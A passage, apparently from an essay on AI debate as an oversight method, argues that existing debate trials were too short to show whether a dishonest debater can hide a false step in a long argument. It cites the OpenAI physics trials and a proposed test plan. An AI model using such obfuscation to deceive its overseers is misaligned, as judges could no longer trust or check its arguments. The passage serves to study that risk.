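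None of these trials tested whether debate weakens as arguments get longer. More rounds give the debaters more time to discuss an argument, but they do not lengthen the argument itself. Researchers would need to hide one false step in arguments of ten, a hundred and a thousand steps, and measure how often the honest debater finds it.

Irving thinks most debate experiments have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, and the sizes of the trials support his view. The debates about stories averaged about 1,000 words, and a debater could read the whole story before starting. A solution to a competition problem fits in a single answer, which Bob can check line by line in his private reasoning. A dishonest debater has few places to hide a flaw in texts this short, so an honest debater's success with them is weak evidence about a proof like Walter's.

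The OpenAI physics trials are still the best evidence about arguments too long for the honest debater to check, and their result was discouraging. Guan and Hou propose tests with many layers of claims, hidden flaws, and steps that are much harder to check than to write, but they put these tests last in their plan because they first need models that can learn to debate at all.
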